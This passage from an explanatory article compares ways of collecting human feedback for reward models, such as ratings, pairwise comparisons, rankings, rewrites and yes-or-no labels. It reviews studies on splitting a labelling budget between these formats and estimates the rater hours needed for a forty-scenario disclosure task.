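Extra training alone probably doesn't explain the gain, because a second stage that used the old ratings converted into pairs scored 92.9, no better than the rating model it started from. Training on comparisons first and ratings second gave 92.2. The advantage of real comparisons was clearer when the researchers trained an assistant directly, without a reward model. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 judges the answers, the assistant trained on comparisons scored 40.4 and the one trained on converted ratings 32.6.

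Converting ratings into pairs also creates ties. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) converted scientists' ratings of research hypotheses this way, and leaving out the tied pairs made the reward models more accurate. The best model still matched human judgements only about 61.5 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. Nobody collected direct comparisons of those hypotheses, so the low accuracy may not be due to the use of ratings.

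The HelpSteer2-Preference test doesn't show that splitting a fixed budget between two formats beats spending it all on one. The model that used both formats did best, but it learned from two sets of judgements on the same responses, while the others learned from one. Its data therefore took more hours of work to collect.

The scores also date from October 2024. *HelpSteer3-Preference* describes the test, RewardBench, as no longer relevant for the best reward models, because several had passed 95 per cent and accidental clues, such as the layout of mathematical answers, revealed some correct choices. A model trained on the HelpSteer2-Preference comparisons scored 77.3 per cent on a harder replacement, RM-Bench, and 68.6 per cent on JudgeBench, which tests whether a model can pick out correct answers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* kept the scaled loss but didn't test ratings against comparisons again.

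A third option may be to turn written feedback into yes-or-no labels, such as whether a response is clear. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) later did this in *RLBFF* using a language model, which had to cite the words in the feedback that supported each label. In a matched test, reward models trained to answer these yes-or-no questions could beat Bradley–Terry models trained on comparisons of the same responses. The best results were 86.2 per cent on RM-Bench and 81.4 per cent on JudgeBench. Users of such a model can also supply their own question, which for the novelist could be whether the response tells her about the missing plot.

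The two kinds of training data again took different amounts of human work, since writing a paragraph takes longer than making a choice. The method also kept a label only if every other rater of the response had raised a similar point, which reduced 1.2 million labels to about 100,000, or 1.27 per piece of feedback. Like HelpSteer3's filter on dissenting comments, this rule could delete the only label that mentions the missing plot. A developer can avoid this by asking every informed rater the yes-or-no question directly.

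### When a split budget does better

Two studies from 2026 examine how to divide a fixed budget among formats. Both use simulations in which every item has one true value. They treat a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item that is just good enough, so ratings and comparisons fit into a single model.

Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, simulated judgements of 100 items. When a comparison cost the same as a rating and the software drew pairs at random, mixing the formats brought no gain, and comparisons alone did slightly better than the rest. Splitting the budget helped when they made three changes:

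- The measure of success gave much more weight to the best items.
- Raters scored items first, and the software used the scores to pick promising pairs for comparison.
- A comparison cost three or eight times as much as a rating.

In the most favourable case, the weighted correlation with the true values rose from about 0.6 with either format alone to over 0.9 with both. How the budget was split made little difference, as long as each format got at least 10 per cent.

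This is because ratings quickly separate good items from bad ones but can't order the best, since they all pass the same standard easily. Comparisons can order them, but random pairs waste most of the effort on items nobody would choose. However, the jump to 0.9 took the equivalent of 1,000 ratings per item, and smaller budgets produced smaller gains.

In *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, Goldberger and Rudi (2026) used a more realistic budget, equivalent to four ratings per item, to pick the best few items from a pool of 10 to 160. They assumed that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down was right 75 per cent of the time and a comparison 85 per cent. Their software chose each new judgement by how much it would reduce uncertainty near the cut-off, then switched near the end to judgements that could immediately change the selection.

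The study measured loss, the gap in quality between the selected items and the true best. The loss with ratings alone was 1.34 to 15.9 times the loss with the adaptive mix. Comparisons alone did about as well as the mix when one comparison cost as much as two ratings. When a comparison cost as much as three ratings, the loss grew by 57 to 167 per cent with comparisons alone and by 43 to 88 per cent with the mix.

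A developer may not need the full adaptive method. A simpler rule split the budget equally between ratings and comparisons, but still used the software to choose which items to judge. The full method beat this rule in 22 of 24 set-ups, by up to 29 per cent. Working in batches raised the loss by only 5 to 8 per cent with 32 batches, but by 31 to 145 per cent with four.

Rating every response first and then comparing only the leaders doesn't save much when there are six responses to the novelist. It becomes useful if the developer has generated 80 responses and wants the best three. If the budget covers 320 ratings and a comparison costs as much as three ratings, the developer could have every response rated twice and spend the other half of the budget on 53 comparisons among the leaders.

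The early ratings must come from people who know about the missing plot. Otherwise, raters could eliminate answers like B before anyone compares them. The assumption of one true value is also a problem. If raters are divided over D, a few early thumbs-up or thumbs-down could decide by chance whether it stays, without revealing the division.

### Forty scenarios in hours

A plan with 40 scenarios, six responses to each and three raters needs 1,800 comparisons (15 × 40 × 3) if every rater compares all fifteen pairs in each scenario. The same plan needs 120 rankings, 720 single ratings, or 120 rewrites if each rater rewrites one response per scenario.

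No study has timed these formats on short disclosures, so the hours depend on assumptions:

- Reading the scenario and the note about the material fact takes 20 seconds.
- Reading one response takes 10 seconds. Responses A to F average 25 words.
- Choosing between two responses, or giving one score, takes 10 seconds.
- Putting six responses in order takes a minute, and writing a better version takes four.

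In *RLBFF*, three volunteers each took less than an hour to compare 126 pieces of feedback with the labels taken from them, or under 29 seconds per piece. As a rough check, this suggests that the 40 seconds assumed here for a rating is not too short.

Raters see the tasks in mixed order, so they reread the scenario for each task. The last three columns double one assumption and leave the others unchanged.

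| Format | Seconds each | Hours | Scenario reading doubled | Response reading doubled | Deciding or writing doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 pairs | 50 | 25.0 | 35.0 | 35.0 | 30.0 |
| 120 rankings | 140 | 4.7 | 5.3 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 720 ratings | 40 | 8.0 | 12.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 120 rewrites | 270 | 9.0 | 9.7 | 9.3 | 17.0 |

Longer scenarios add ten hours to the pairwise comparisons but less than one hour to the rankings, because people read the scenario only once to rank six responses. The time needed for rewrites depends almost entirely on how fast people write.

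The developer can save time by grouping tasks. If a rater handles all fifteen pairs from a scenario in one sitting, she reads the scenario only once, and the total falls from 25 hours to 15.7. Grouping the six ratings cuts their total to 4.7 hours, the same as ranking. But grouped ratings no longer show how each response comes across alone.

Collecting two scores and a choice in one task, as HelpSteer2-Preference did, would take 70 seconds, compared with 130 seconds for separate tasks. The combined task suits a developer who wants informed verdicts for training a reward model, but it is the wrong choice for testing whether the format changes the verdict.

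Three raters are also too few to detect a divided public. If people split evenly between B and D, three randomly chosen raters will all choose the same response a quarter of the time, so about ten out of 40 such scenarios would look settled. If comparing fewer pairs saves hours, it is usually better to use those hours to add more raters.

### Mixes for three aims

Each mix below fits within the 25 hours that three raters would need to judge every pair.

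| Aim | What raters do | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Order the response strategies | Nine people rank the six responses in every scenario | 14.0 |
| | The same nine compare two close pairs per scenario | 10.0 |
| | They give written reasons for 60 of those votes | 1.0 |
| Set a minimum standard of disclosure | Five informed people give each response two scores, one response at a time | 16.7 |
| | The same five compare the responses that pass | 8.3 |
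| Discover better responses | Three people each rewrite one response per scenario and explain the change | 11.0 |
| | An informed checker screens the 120 rewrites | 1.3 |
| | Fifteen people compare each rewrite that passes with the best existing response | 12.5 |

Rankings give the general order cheaply, and the extra votes go to the pairs that rankings order least reliably, such as C against D. Nine people are still too few to measure the size of two camps precisely, but each person judges 40 scenarios, so the developer can see whether the same people keep taking the same side. The written reasons should come from people on both sides of the vote.

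**Setting a minimum standard** requires ratings, because comparisons determine only the gaps between rewards. The best model from HelpSteer2-Preference scored benchmark responses from −33.5 to 2.65, and a response that scored −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse of its pair. Scores from the models trained on ratings mostly stayed between 0 and 4, where each number had a stated meaning.

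The two scores are for disclosure and for the impression left on the novelist. If A, B and C pass in a typical scenario, comparing them takes 3 × 40 × 5 = 600 votes. The developer then trains two reward models, one to reject any response with a predicted disclosure score below 4 and one to rank the rest.

**Discovering better responses.** The rewriters should start from blunt answers like A as well as incomplete ones like D. The screen removes rewrites that would still leave the novelist unaware of the fault. The 12.5-hour estimate assumes that half of the 120 rewrites pass. Each rewrite that passes is then compared with the best existing response, because beating D proves little when B is available.

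With fifteen votes per rewrite, the developer can detect only a large improvement. A rewrite exactly as good as B would win at least 12 of 15 votes about 1.8 per cent of the time, so among 60 such rewrites, roughly one would look like a clear winner by chance. The developer should retest the apparent winners with new raters before using them as examples for the assistant.

A wrong assumption would also affect this third mix the most. If each rewrite takes eight minutes instead of four, writing and explaining the rewrites uses 19 of the 25 hours. After screening, there is time for only five or six votes on each surviving rewrite. Timing a dozen tasks in each format beforehand would take one person less than two hours, and the developer could then set the numbers based on her own raters' speed.
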